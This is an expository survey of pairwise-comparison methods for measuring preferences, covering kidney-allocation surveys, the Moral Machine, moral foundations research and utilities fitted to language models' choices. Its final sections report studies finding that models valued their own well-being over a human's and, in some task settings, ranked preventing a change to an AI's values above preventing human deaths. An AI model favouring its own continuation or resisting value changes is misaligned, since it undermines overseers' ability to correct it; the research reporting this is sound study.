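Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from conflict as reasons why someone may be unable to choose. Most people would be indifferent about whether a trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich, since neither matters, but they might be in conflict about whether it should hit their mother or 1,000 strangers, since there are very strong reasons on both sides.

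In their model, a person has several priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting her family. She adds up the support for each option separately. She is indifferent if neither option has much support, and in conflict if both have plenty and the totals are almost equal.

| State | Support for A | Support for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Indifference | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

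The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it treats the two cases alike. It predicts that she will choose A 62% of the time in both, given the noise level that Flanigan and Si assume in their simulations. They prove that Bradley–Terry is the special case of their model in which neither indifference nor conflict can arise and every priority can be applied one case at a time.

A small improvement can help distinguish someone who is conflicted about two patients from someone who thinks them exactly equal. If one patient would gain an extra year of life, that should settle the choice for the person who thought them equal, but the conflicted person may well remain conflicted. If she does, she judges neither patient better but does not think them equally good either, so her judgements are incomplete and no utility function represents them.

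A person who is forced to choose may answer arbitrarily. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with different priorities and tried three ways they might resolve indecision. A learner that assumed the Bradley–Terry model then used their answers to choose among five candidates. The table shows how far its choices fell short of the best candidate, as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst.

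| When undecided, the person | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks whoever is most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The damage is slight on a typical decision, but the average understates the harm to a patient in one of the worst cases.

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report that they were undecided. They measured the total error in the estimated weights, which ranges from 0 to 2. At a moderate level of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 when the learner used these reports. It was 0.16 when people had to choose, even though their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and 0.34 when the learner discarded the undecided answers. With the reports, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, a realistic number for a survey. A single "can't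 decide" option worked almost as well as separate options for conflict and indifference.

The reports help because "can't decide" is informative. If someone is torn between five more years of life and one more dependent, the two must matter about equally to her. A forced choice would show at most which one matters more to her.

However, the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise. Real people may claim to be undecided to avoid the effort of choosing. The learner also picked its questions to be as informative as possible, and the benefit may be smaller if the questions are random. When indecision was most widespread, forced choices worked better.

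Some evidence suggests that real people are often undecided. Flanigan and Si reexamined the 20 kidney interviews and found signs of indecision in 18 of them. They used generous criteria, counting hedging and self-correction, and two of the three pairs came from a set that people were known to find difficult.

The algorithm must still give the kidney to someone, and Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients care who gets it even if the person judging them has no preference. But if the designers know that most people cannot choose between two patients, they can use a lottery or the waiting list instead of relying on a narrow majority of forced answers.

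### What single pairs cannot reveal

Some moral priorities concern a rule's overall results. Suppose 55% of the patients waiting for a kidney belong to group A and 45% to group B, and someone wants each group to get its fair share. If there are two kidneys to allocate, giving one to each group is nearly perfect by her standards. Giving both to A is bad, and giving both to B is slightly worse.

A researcher asks her who should get the first kidney. Her answer depends on who will get the second, which the question doesn't mention. If B will get the second, she wants A to get the first, and vice versa. Flanigan and Si score such rules by adding up the squared differences between each group's share and its target. On that measure, choosing A improves the result by 0.60 if B will get the second kidney, and choosing B improves it by 0.40 if A will. If she gives both cases equal weight, she will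 lean towards A.

She gives the same answer about the second kidney, for the same reason. A researcher who takes her two answers at face value will conclude that she wants both kidneys to go to A. Giving both to A misses her targets by 0.405 in total, while giving one to each group misses them by only 0.005.

If she wanted exactly half of the kidneys to go to each group, the two improvements would cancel out, and her answers would not reflect this priority at all. Even a slight preference for her own relatives would then decide every answer. Flanigan and Si prove that, in cases like this, no amount of data from single pairs can show how much the priority matters to her.

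They suggest asking people to describe how the rule should behave, then using pairwise comparisons to estimate the weight of each priority. They have not yet tried this with real people, and turning someone's words into a formula is hard.

A researcher could also ask people to compare whole rules. The person above could easily choose between a rule that gives both kidneys to A and one that gives a kidney to each group. But the number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of patients. Even the eight imaginary patients of Freedman and colleagues form 28 pairs, and there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways to decide them all.

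Showing people the results of a few rules would be more practical. The 289 people in that survey chose between individual patients. Under the resulting algorithm, healthy 30-year-olds who rarely drank received a match nearly twice as often as 70-year-old heavy drinkers with skin cancer in remission. The survey had no question about whether people wanted a gap that large.

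## Population rankings from trolley and vignette surveys

The 289 people in the kidney survey each judged all 28 pairs of patients. Surveys of whole populations usually ask each person only a few questions, out of thousands or even millions, and then combine everyone's answers. This lets researchers cover far more cases, estimate averages precisely and compare countries or political groups. But the combined ranking may not match the ranking of any one person.

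### Three consistent people and a cycle

Suppose that three people rank the options in Thomson's trolley case as follows.

| Person | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Die oneself | Kill one | Let five die |
| Ben | Kill one | Let five die | Die oneself |
| Carla | Let five die | Die oneself | Kill one |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose a bystander can save five people by dying or by killing someone else, or can let the five die. Anna wants the five to live and would rather die than kill, so she ranks dying first, killing one second and letting five die last. Ben also wants them to live but thinks it wrong to throw away one's own life, so he ranks killing one first, letting five die second and dying last. Carla would let events take their course and thinks killing someone else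 is the worst option, so she ranks letting five die first, dying second and killing one last. By two votes to one, they prefer dying to killing one, killing one to letting five die, and letting five die to dying.

A large survey of people like these three would find a 67% majority on each pair. It would find the same majorities in a population where nobody has a ranking, if two-thirds of people hold this cycle themselves and the other third hold the reverse cycle. If each person answers only one question, the survey can't distinguish the two populations. A Bradley–Terry scale fitted to either would give all three options the same utility and predict a 50% split on every pair. (Averaging one language model's answers over many prompts can hide the same difference.)

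A majority cycle among three options can occur only if each option is somebody's worst, so there could be no cycle if nobody ranked killing one worst. Even if each person were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a large group would produce a cycle only about 9% of the time. The risk grows with more options.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016 to find out how the public thought self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable accidents. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Researchers have since used the website's dilemmas to test language models.

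Each dilemma shows a car whose brakes have failed. It can stay on course or swerve, and either way it will kill a group of one to five characters and spare another. The user clicks on the outcome they prefer. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 consist of two on each of six attributes: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In all 12, the website also randomizes which group will die if the car stays on course, whether one group is in the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

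These 12 dilemmas are drawn from about 26 million possibilities, so a user almost never sees the same one twice. The website's data therefore can't show whether a user would answer the same dilemma the same way again or, barring an extraordinary coincidence, whether one person's answers form a cycle. Most of the kidney surveys have the same limitations.

Awad and colleagues instead used conjoint analysis to estimate an average effect for each attribute. For age, they subtracted the share of older groups that users spared from the share of younger groups that users spared. Because the other features varied at random, they should balance out. The effect of age was 0.49. Every age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one, so the two shares add up to 100%, and an effect of 0.49 means that users spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The effect of staying on course was only 0.06,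 which means that users chose to stay on course about 53% of the time.

The strongest preference was for sparing humans over pets, followed by sparing more lives and sparing the young. Preferences for people crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people, women and pedestrians were weaker.

Even this order depends on which dilemmas the website showed. Gender dilemmas always set women against men, and species dilemmas always set humans against pets. Awad and colleagues note in their supplement that if dilemmas with similar groups on both sides had equal weight, the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status would halve, while the effect of number would stay the same. Sparing more lives would then have a larger effect than sparing humans over pets, even with the same responses from participants.

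The method also assumes that an answer doesn't depend on the dilemmas a user has already seen. Di Nucci's survey and Wiegmann and Meyer's experiment suggest that this assumption is doubtful for trolley cases. The website shuffled its dilemmas, which spreads order effects across them but doesn't remove them.

### Why average effects are not a ranking

An average effect depends on both how many people have a preference and how often that preference decides their choices. Suppose every dilemma in a survey is a choice between sparing a woman and sparing a man. Half of the dilemmas have no traffic signals, and in the other half one of the two, chosen at random, is crossing illegally. Three of the five respondents always spare whoever is crossing legally, and they spare the man when there are no signals. The other two always spare the woman. On average, the woman is spared in 55% of choices, even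 though most respondents spare the man when there are no signals.

Three of the five people spare the woman a quarter of the time, and the other two always spare her. The woman survives in 55% of choices, so the average effect is 0.10 in favor of women. Yet the first three, a majority, would spare the man if nothing else distinguished the two. The average favors women because the minority always chooses by sex, while the majority does so only to break ties.

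Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that such reversals can happen even when every respondent is rational. They conclude that average effects don't measure majority preferences. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2022) defends average effects as a meaningful way to combine individual preferences. The two positions are compatible in the example, because the 0.10 correctly describes how often respondents spared women across this set of dilemmas but doesn't measure what most of them prefer.

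The list of effects also ranks attributes, while a car would have to choose between outcomes. Knowing that the number of people has a larger effect than their age is not enough to decide whether to spare one child or two pensioners. That decision requires weighing the two attributes against each other, and two people who weigh them differently could disagree about it while contributing to the same averages.

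The Moral Machine's users chose to take part, so its averages do not represent the world's population. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. Among the 492,921 users who gave personal details, all nine effects kept the same direction when users were divided by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. The strength of the effects varied more between countries. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one that included Latin America.

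Some of the preferences may come from the form of the question. A user who thinks a car should ignore age and status has no way to say so, because every click spares one group and kills the other. Bigman and Gray argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the trolley-type format creates the apparent wish for unequal treatment. Even an accurate measure of public opinion would not settle what cars should do. In 2017 a German government commission ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences on the website.

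### Turning the answers into votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people to build a system that could choose for a car. It works in four steps:

1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes.
2. A computer fits a model to each voter's answers, with a weight for each of 23 features, such as the number of girls in the group or whether its members are passengers.
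3. The computer averages the weights of all the voters.
4. In an emergency, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

The second step uses the simplest version of Thurstone's model and computes each outcome's utility as a weighted sum of its features, as in the kidney surveys. If β is a voter's list of weights, and x and z are the features of two outcomes, the voter chooses x over z with probability Φ(β · (x − z)). Here β · (x − z) is the difference in utility between the two outcomes, and Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of that difference.

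The last step looks simpler than an election, which can be run under many rules that can produce different winners. Plurality picks the option that the most voters rank first. The Borda count gives each option points for its position in each voter's ranking and picks the one with the highest total. Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most pairwise majority votes. A car about to crash would not have time to apply any of these rules to over a million voters.

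Noothigattu and colleagues avoid the problem with a property they call swap-dominance. One option swap-dominates another if every ranking that puts the first above the second is at least as common as the same ranking with those two swapped. For dying oneself to swap-dominate killing one, all three of these must hold:

| Ranking | Must be at least as common as |
|---|---|
| Die oneself, kill one, let five die | Kill one, die oneself, let five die |
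| Die oneself, let five die, kill one | Kill one, let five die, die oneself |
| Let five die, die oneself, kill one | Let five die, kill one, die oneself |

If a single Thurstone scale describes the voters, the option with the highest average utility provably swap-dominates all the others, and any reasonable voting rule will choose it as a winner, possibly in a tie. A rule is "reasonable" if it treats all voters alike and all options alike, and if an option never loses by moving up in someone's ranking. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all qualify, so the car can compare average utilities instead of running an election.

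However, the theorem applies to the averaged model, not to the voters. Anna, Ben and Carla violate the second condition in the table, since Ben holds the ranking on the right and nobody holds the one on the left. Killing one also does not swap-dominate dying oneself. The voting rules agree in the fourth step because the third step replaced the voters with a single scale, which can't contain a cycle.

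Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer more consistently. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla each have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for their best, second and worst options, and that their rankings differ so that every option averages 1. If Anna answers more consistently than the others, her fitted utilities might instead be 4 for dying oneself, 2 for killing one and 0 for letting five die. The averages become 1.67, 1.33 and 1, so the system would choose dying oneself, although Ben and Carla both prefer letting five die to dying oneself. In Thurstone's model, Anna's larger utilities mean only that her answers vary less, which isn't an obvious reason to give her more influence.

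When Noothigattu and colleagues tested the system on 3,000 dilemmas, it picked the same winner as a Borda count over the voters' separate models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. So averaging the models loses little, but the test doesn't show that the models describe the voters. Each voter had made only about 14 comparisons, too few to determine the model's 23 weights. In simulations with just 10 features, the system needed 30 comparisons per voter to find the right winner 84% of the time, and 100 to reach 92%. The researchers acknowledge the shortage and point to later research that eases it by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help fit each voter's model. They also note that some users may be poorly informed or answer too quickly, and expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out across voters. Random errors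 plausibly would, but not errors that many people share, such as those caused by the question's format.

### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined the averaging step by imagining a population with two groups. Everyone within a group has the same weights. A fair compromise might let a minority that makes up 30% of the population win 30% of the cases on which the groups disagree. Feffer and colleagues show that averaging gives it less, and that its share shrinks as the groups move further apart. Their formulas imply these figures for a 30% minority:

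| Cases on which the groups disagree | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

The minority loses out because opposing weights cancel when they are averaged. If the two groups had exactly opposite weights, the average would be proportional to the majority's weights, only smaller. Since the car picks the option with the highest score, it would make the same choices as if only the majority's weights had been used.

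These results assume that people report their weights honestly. If each group instead reports whatever weights serve it best, there may be no stable outcome, and in any stable outcome the majority wins every dispute. It can do this by exaggerating its differences from the minority until the average matches its true view. Users of a website with no power over any car had little reason to exaggerate, but people voting on real rules would have a reason to.

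The alternatives to averaging also have drawbacks. An ordinary majority vote on each case would give the minority no influence, so averaging gives it more influence than voting if everyone reports their weights honestly. Taking the median of each weight also lets the majority decide every dispute. Choosing one person at random and following their weights gives each group influence in exact proportion to its size on average, and nobody gains by lying. But this method ignores everyone else's weights, and Feffer and colleagues note that people may not accept leaving so much to chance.

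*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested voting rules designed to give groups influence over a series of decisions in proportion to their size. It fitted a model to each country's Moral Machine answers and used the models' outputs as the countries' votes. All five proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly across countries than a single model trained on everyone's answers, and they raised satisfaction among the less satisfied countries.

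### Three sacrifices in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also included three traditional trolley cases. In Switch, a man can save five people by diverting a boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, he can save them by pushing someone into the boxcar's path. Loop is like Switch, except that the side track leads back to the five, so the boxcar would still reach them if the one person's body did not stop it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analyzed the answers of people who had judged all three cases, from countries with at least 200 such people, in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*.

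| Case | Chose the sacrifice (average of countries) |
|---|---|
| Switch | 81% |
| Loop | 72% |
| Footbridge | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries. In two of the 19 countries covered by an earlier project, slightly more people chose the sacrifice in Loop than in Switch, but the samples were small and the differences were not significant. Willingness to sacrifice someone varied much more across countries than the order did. People in China and Japan were much less willing than people in the United States. Willingness was higher in countries where people form new relationships easily, perhaps because people there risk less by expressing an unpopular view.

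In each case, participants chose between acting and doing nothing, and they never compared the three sacrifices with one another. The percentages therefore show how many people thought the man should act. A single person's answers can't produce the full order, because two answers can sort three cases into only two groups. Someone who thinks the man should act in Switch and Loop but not in Footbridge hasn't said which of the first two is more acceptable.

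The averages would fit a population in which everyone's answers are consistent with the order in the table: 51% would always act, 21% would refuse only in Footbridge, 9% would act only in Switch and 19% would never act. They would also fit a population in which many of those who refuse in Switch are willing to push in Footbridge. The order describes how common the three answers are, so it could hold in every country even if some people's own answers don't follow it.

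The sample was not representative. Of the roughly 20,000 people who gave personal details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. The order was identical among young, educated internet users in 42 countries, which is still good evidence that it doesn't depend on national culture, but weaker evidence about older people or those who are rarely online.

### Left and right compare 74 wrongs

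The political scientists Jack Blumenau and Benjamin Lauderdale asked people to compare moral violations directly. They wanted to test moral foundations theory's claim that liberals mostly value care and fairness, while conservatives also put great weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity. The evidence for this claim came largely from questionnaires that ask people to rate abstract considerations, such as whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority. One person may imagine a rude child and another a mutinous soldier, so their ratings may differ even if they have the same values.

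In February 2022 the polling company YouGov showed 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States pairs of short stories from a set of 74. The stories came from the same collection as the seven kinds of wrongdoing. In one pair, a man lies about how many days he has taken off work, and another leaves his dog out in the rain as a punishment. Respondents said which act was worse or that the two were about the same. Each respondent judged only six of the 2,701 possible pairs, so the ranking comes almost entirely from combining different people's answers.

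Blumenau and Lauderdale used a Bradley–Terry model with two additions. The first makes room for ties. If the first act is more severe than the second by d, and c measures how readily people call two acts the same, then in simplified form:

P(first is worse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − c)))

P(second is worse) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + c))

The remaining probability is the probability of answering "about the same". If d is 1 and c is 0.5, 62% of people will call the first act worse, 18% will call the second worse, and 20% will answer "about the same".

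The second addition makes the model hierarchical. It splits the severity of each story into two parts:

severity of a story = average severity for its principle + the story's own deviation

Each story appeared in only a few hundred comparisons, so an estimate from those alone would be rough. The model pulls each story's estimate towards the average for its principle, and does so more strongly when the story's own data are weak. The researchers can also use the model to calculate how much of the variation in severity the principles explain.

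The answer was 38% in Britain and 31% in the United States. In both countries, violations of care, fairness and sanctity were judged worse on average than violations of authority and loyalty, but most of the variation was between stories about the same principle. If a survey ranks principles by comparing one story for each, a different choice of stories could easily produce a different order.

To study politics, Blumenau and Lauderdale let each story's severity differ between ideological groups and estimated the correlation between the groups' scales. In April 2023 they repeated the exercise with 2,321 Americans who compared the questionnaire's abstract statements in pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean the groups agreed perfectly about relative severity or importance, and 0 would mean no agreement.

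| Items compared | Left and right | Strongly left and strongly right |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, Britain | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Stories, United States | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Abstract statements, United States | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Conservatives and liberals disagreed about which principles mattered most but largely agreed about which acts were worse. Both experiments used pairwise comparisons and the same model, so the contrast can't be due to rating in one and comparing in the other.

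However, part of it may come from the range of the items. The stories differed in severity far more than the statements differed in importance, and a wider range raises the correlation. Suppose that each group's scale departs from a shared one by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The groups' scales will correlate at about 0.92 if the shared severities have a standard deviation of 1, but at only 0.5 if that standard deviation is 0.3, even though the groups disagree by the same amount in both cases.

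This can't explain everything, because when Blumenau and Lauderdale looked at each principle separately, the links between ideology and judgement were weaker for the stories than for the statements on every principle except loyalty. They also chose stories that avoid overtly political subjects, to stop people from answering as their party would, so the agreement may not extend to disputes such as abortion.

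The correlations also compare group averages, which can match even when the people within each group disagree. If 60% of liberals and 60% of conservatives think lying about days off is worse than leaving the dog in the rain, the group averages for that pair are identical. But a liberal and a conservative chosen at random will still disagree about it 48% of the time.

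## Utilities fitted to the choices of language models

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also combine many people's comparisons into a single scale. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, a second program that can score any answer. Researchers also study language models themselves by making them choose between outcomes and inferring their values from the choices.

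### One formula, two uses

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If a reward model scores two answers at 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. The training penalty is −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice a person made. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. Over many comparisons, training moves the scores towards those that best fit people's choices. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

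A single scale treats disagreement between people as noise. If 60% of people prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones, the best-fitting scores put blunt answers about 0.4 higher, and a language model trained to maximize its score will tend to be blunt with everyone. The kidney algorithm turned a 60% preference for the younger patient into a fixed rule in the same way.

Language models usually select words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. When researchers fit a scale to a model's own choices, this variation is the noise. Fitting one scale assumes that each outcome has a fixed value and that the answers vary randomly around it. "Preference" here means only a pattern of choices, whatever produces it.

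### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The work that made this second use prominent comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They warn against confusing the two uses, since a reward model guides what a language model writes but does not define the values that the language model ends up with. To measure those values, they tested 23 language models in five steps:

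1. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid strike, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs.
2. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked in both orders and usually put each question ten times.
3. They chose pairs adaptively, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. After fitting a rough scale to some random pairs, they added pairs that were close together on it and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They then refitted the scale and repeated the process.
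4. They fitted Thurstone's model, giving each outcome its own average utility and its own spread.
5. They checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the model's usual choice on pairs left out of the fit.

Mazeika and colleagues measured models' capability by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for more capable models, which were also more decisive. For the largest models, the probability that preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers.

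Cycles can become rarer just because a model gives the same answer more often when a comparison is repeated, so the fall in cycles among larger models is weaker evidence of more orderly preferences than it looks. The Bradley–Terry judge who produced a cycle 13% of the time would produce one only 0.4% of the time if her options were three units apart instead of one, although her ranking would be the same.

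The test with gambles is more demanding. If two outcomes have utilities of 0 and 2, an even chance of each should have a utility of 1. The fitted distances between utilities depend on how often a model's choice between two outcomes changes, and the method does not require the model's choices about gambles to fit the same scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of more capable models came closer to fitting it, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as with a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election.

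Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They concluded that language models develop value systems as they grow, and that these systems increasingly guide what the models do.

### Ten lives for one

The best-known results of the study are its exchange rates. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people (or animals, or years of healthy life) in an outcome and fitted a curve for each group:

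U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people, and a and b are constants for the group. Comparing two groups' curves gives the number of people in one group that has the same utility as a given number in the other. By this method, one Japanese life had about the same utility for OpenAI's GPT-4o as ten American lives, and one atheist life about the same as ten Christian lives. The model's own well-being also had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model's answers may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

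Small differences in utility can produce large exchange rates. If a is 0.5 for both countries and b is 1.15 higher for Japan, the exchange rate is exp(1.15 / 0.5), or about ten Americans for one Japanese person. If every outcome has a spread of 1, the model with these utilities saves one Japanese person over one American 79% of the time. If it did so 60% of the time, the gap in b would be only about 0.35 and the exchange rate would be about two to one. A change in wording that makes the model somewhat less decisive could therefore reduce the exchange rate by a factor of five.

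Exchange rates also require the distances between utilities to be consistent, which a good ranking does not guarantee. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking language models to judge how much a person would pay for various items. A person who would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another should be indifferent between keeping the second item and paying $20 to swap it for the first. The models' answers departed from this pattern, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize them. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results do not directly test GPT-4o's exchange rates, but they show that language models can give inconsistent numbers.

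### Making an outcome slightly better

A utility function should also predict choices about new outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to the original, it should prefer the improved version to B. If it prefers B instead, its preferences form a cycle.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built such a test from the outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote six more versions of each outcome, three worse and three better, and kept 100 sets of seven after people and another language model checked them. They then had the model being tested choose between every version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A set passes against a given outcome if the model chooses each better version at least as often as any worse one. The table shows the pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest.

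| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, which counts against the claim that coherence rises steadily with size. All three models did better when they reasoned before answering. Mazeika and colleagues had asked models to answer with a single letter, so their method may understate how coherent a model can be when it reasons first.

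One stray answer out of 140 can make a set fail, so a pass rate of 41% does not mean that the model was badly confused in the other 59%. However, a model also passes if it rejects all seven versions every time, even if it is insensitive to the improvements. The low scores are therefore good evidence that these models often react to small changes in ways that one utility function would not predict, but they don't show how large the reversals were.

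### Strong stochastic transitivity

Another way to test for a single scale is to look at choice probabilities. If x is above y and y is above z, the distance from x to z is the sum of the two shorter distances, so the choice between x and z should be at least as decisive as either of the others. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity:

If P(xy) ≥ 1/2 and P(yz) ≥ 1/2, then P(xz) ≥ the larger of P(xy) and P(yz)

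The judge of wrongs with probabilities of 73%, 73% and 60% falls 13 percentage points short of this condition. A check of held-out accuracy would not reveal the failure, because the ranking x, y, z predicts her more common choice on all three pairs.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measured such shortfalls in seven models that anyone can download. The models compared items within four sets of 50, judging which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities was larger, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people from the Moral Machine a car should sacrifice. The researchers gave each model every pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

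They then estimated how large the average shortfall would be if one scale with random noise had produced the answers. The observed shortfall exceeded this estimate for nearly every model and set of items. It was still larger when they analyzed each order and each version of the instructions separately, so differences in order or instructions can't explain the gap. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

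Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain such answers, whatever the noise. But their test assumes the same noise for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own spread. Unequal spreads can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Thurstone's formula gives 92% for x over y, 63% for y over z and only 74% for x over z, because judgements of z vary so much.

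So an excess shortfall rules out the Bradley–Terry model but not necessarily the fit used in *Utility Engineering*. Majority cycles like the one with the athlete rule out both, because in Thurstone's model with independent noise, the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Counting how many more triples form majority cycles than chance would produce would be a fairer test of the 2025 claim.

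### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model follows several orderings, perhaps because it learned from text by millions of people with incompatible values. For each answer, their statistical model picks one ordering at random and applies a Bradley–Terry scale to it, with some chance that the answer is purely random instead. This is close to the random utility model that fitted the 28 people who compared wrongs, although Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" to mean a single scale with noise.

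They summarize the result as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering accounts for every answer and 2 if two orderings account for half each. The table gives this number for the Moral Machine items. Its middle column shows how far the average shortfall exceeded the one expected from a single scale, as a median across the fixed versions of the question.

| Judge | Excess shortfall (percentage points) | Effective number of orderings |
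|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| People on the website | | 2.6 |

The human answers split into three orderings. The most common, with a weight of 59%, favors sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, ranks doctors, executives and people crossing legally above children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 followed a single ordering, similar to the most common human one.

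Several orderings often predicted new pairs better than one scale did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-life questions. But several orderings can't fully explain the violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Gemma 4 violated it on the Moral Machine items, and OLMo's violations on half-lives were among the largest in the study, yet the method found only one ordering in each model's answers to those questions. The figure of 4.9 orderings for DeepSeek-R1 is doubtful because the method allowed at most five and became less accurate at five in tests with artificial data.

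Several orderings do not necessarily mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 also had about three orderings when it compared the populations of cities. Two of them put Denver third among the 50 cities, and the most common one put it 41st. A city's population is a fact, so these differences reflect confusion about that fact. Some of the moral orderings might also come from confusion, such as inconsistent readings of a character's description.

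The models answered each question separately, so the data don't show which answers come from the same ordering. The method infers the orderings from the proportions for each pair and from the assumption that each ordering has a Bradley–Terry scale. Experiments on people have the same problem, which Birnbaum addressed by repeating questions within a session. Researchers could ask a language model about several pairs in one conversation to see whether its answers fit one ordering, although seeing its earlier answers might make its later ones more consistent.

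### The same outcomes in a school essay and a vlog

People usually ask language models to do a task, and the task may affect the choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or put unrelated computer code before them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task by having five models make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog, or with no task. Each model could reason briefly before choosing.

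The researchers tested all 1,225 pairs of 50 outcomes 20 times in each setting. They fitted a separate Thurstone scale for each setting, with "no change" fixed at zero. Four outcomes concerned the model itself, including preventing its shutdown, preventing a change to its values, and being replaced.

The rankings were similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the correlation would be that high even if each of 50 outcomes moved about four places. It is high partly because, in almost any setting, curing a disease ranks above receiving a dollar, which ranks above nuclear war. Trhlik and colleagues found that 60.8% of individual outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings.

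| Kind of outcome | Average change in rank | Share of changes that were significant |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human lives | 2.9 places | 24% |
| The model itself | 2.7 places | 22% |
| AI gaining resources | 2.7 places | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 places | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 places | 7% |

The two Llama models and Qwen ranked the outcomes for the model itself in the same order in every setting, but Mistral Small 4 did not. Two of its rankings correlated at only 0.40, which amounts to a few swaps, since swapping two neighbors among four outcomes already lowers the correlation to 0.8. The comparison with human lives matters more for safety, and it also varied by setting. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given region, for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two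 regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three settings, so a safety test in any one setting would have missed this variation.

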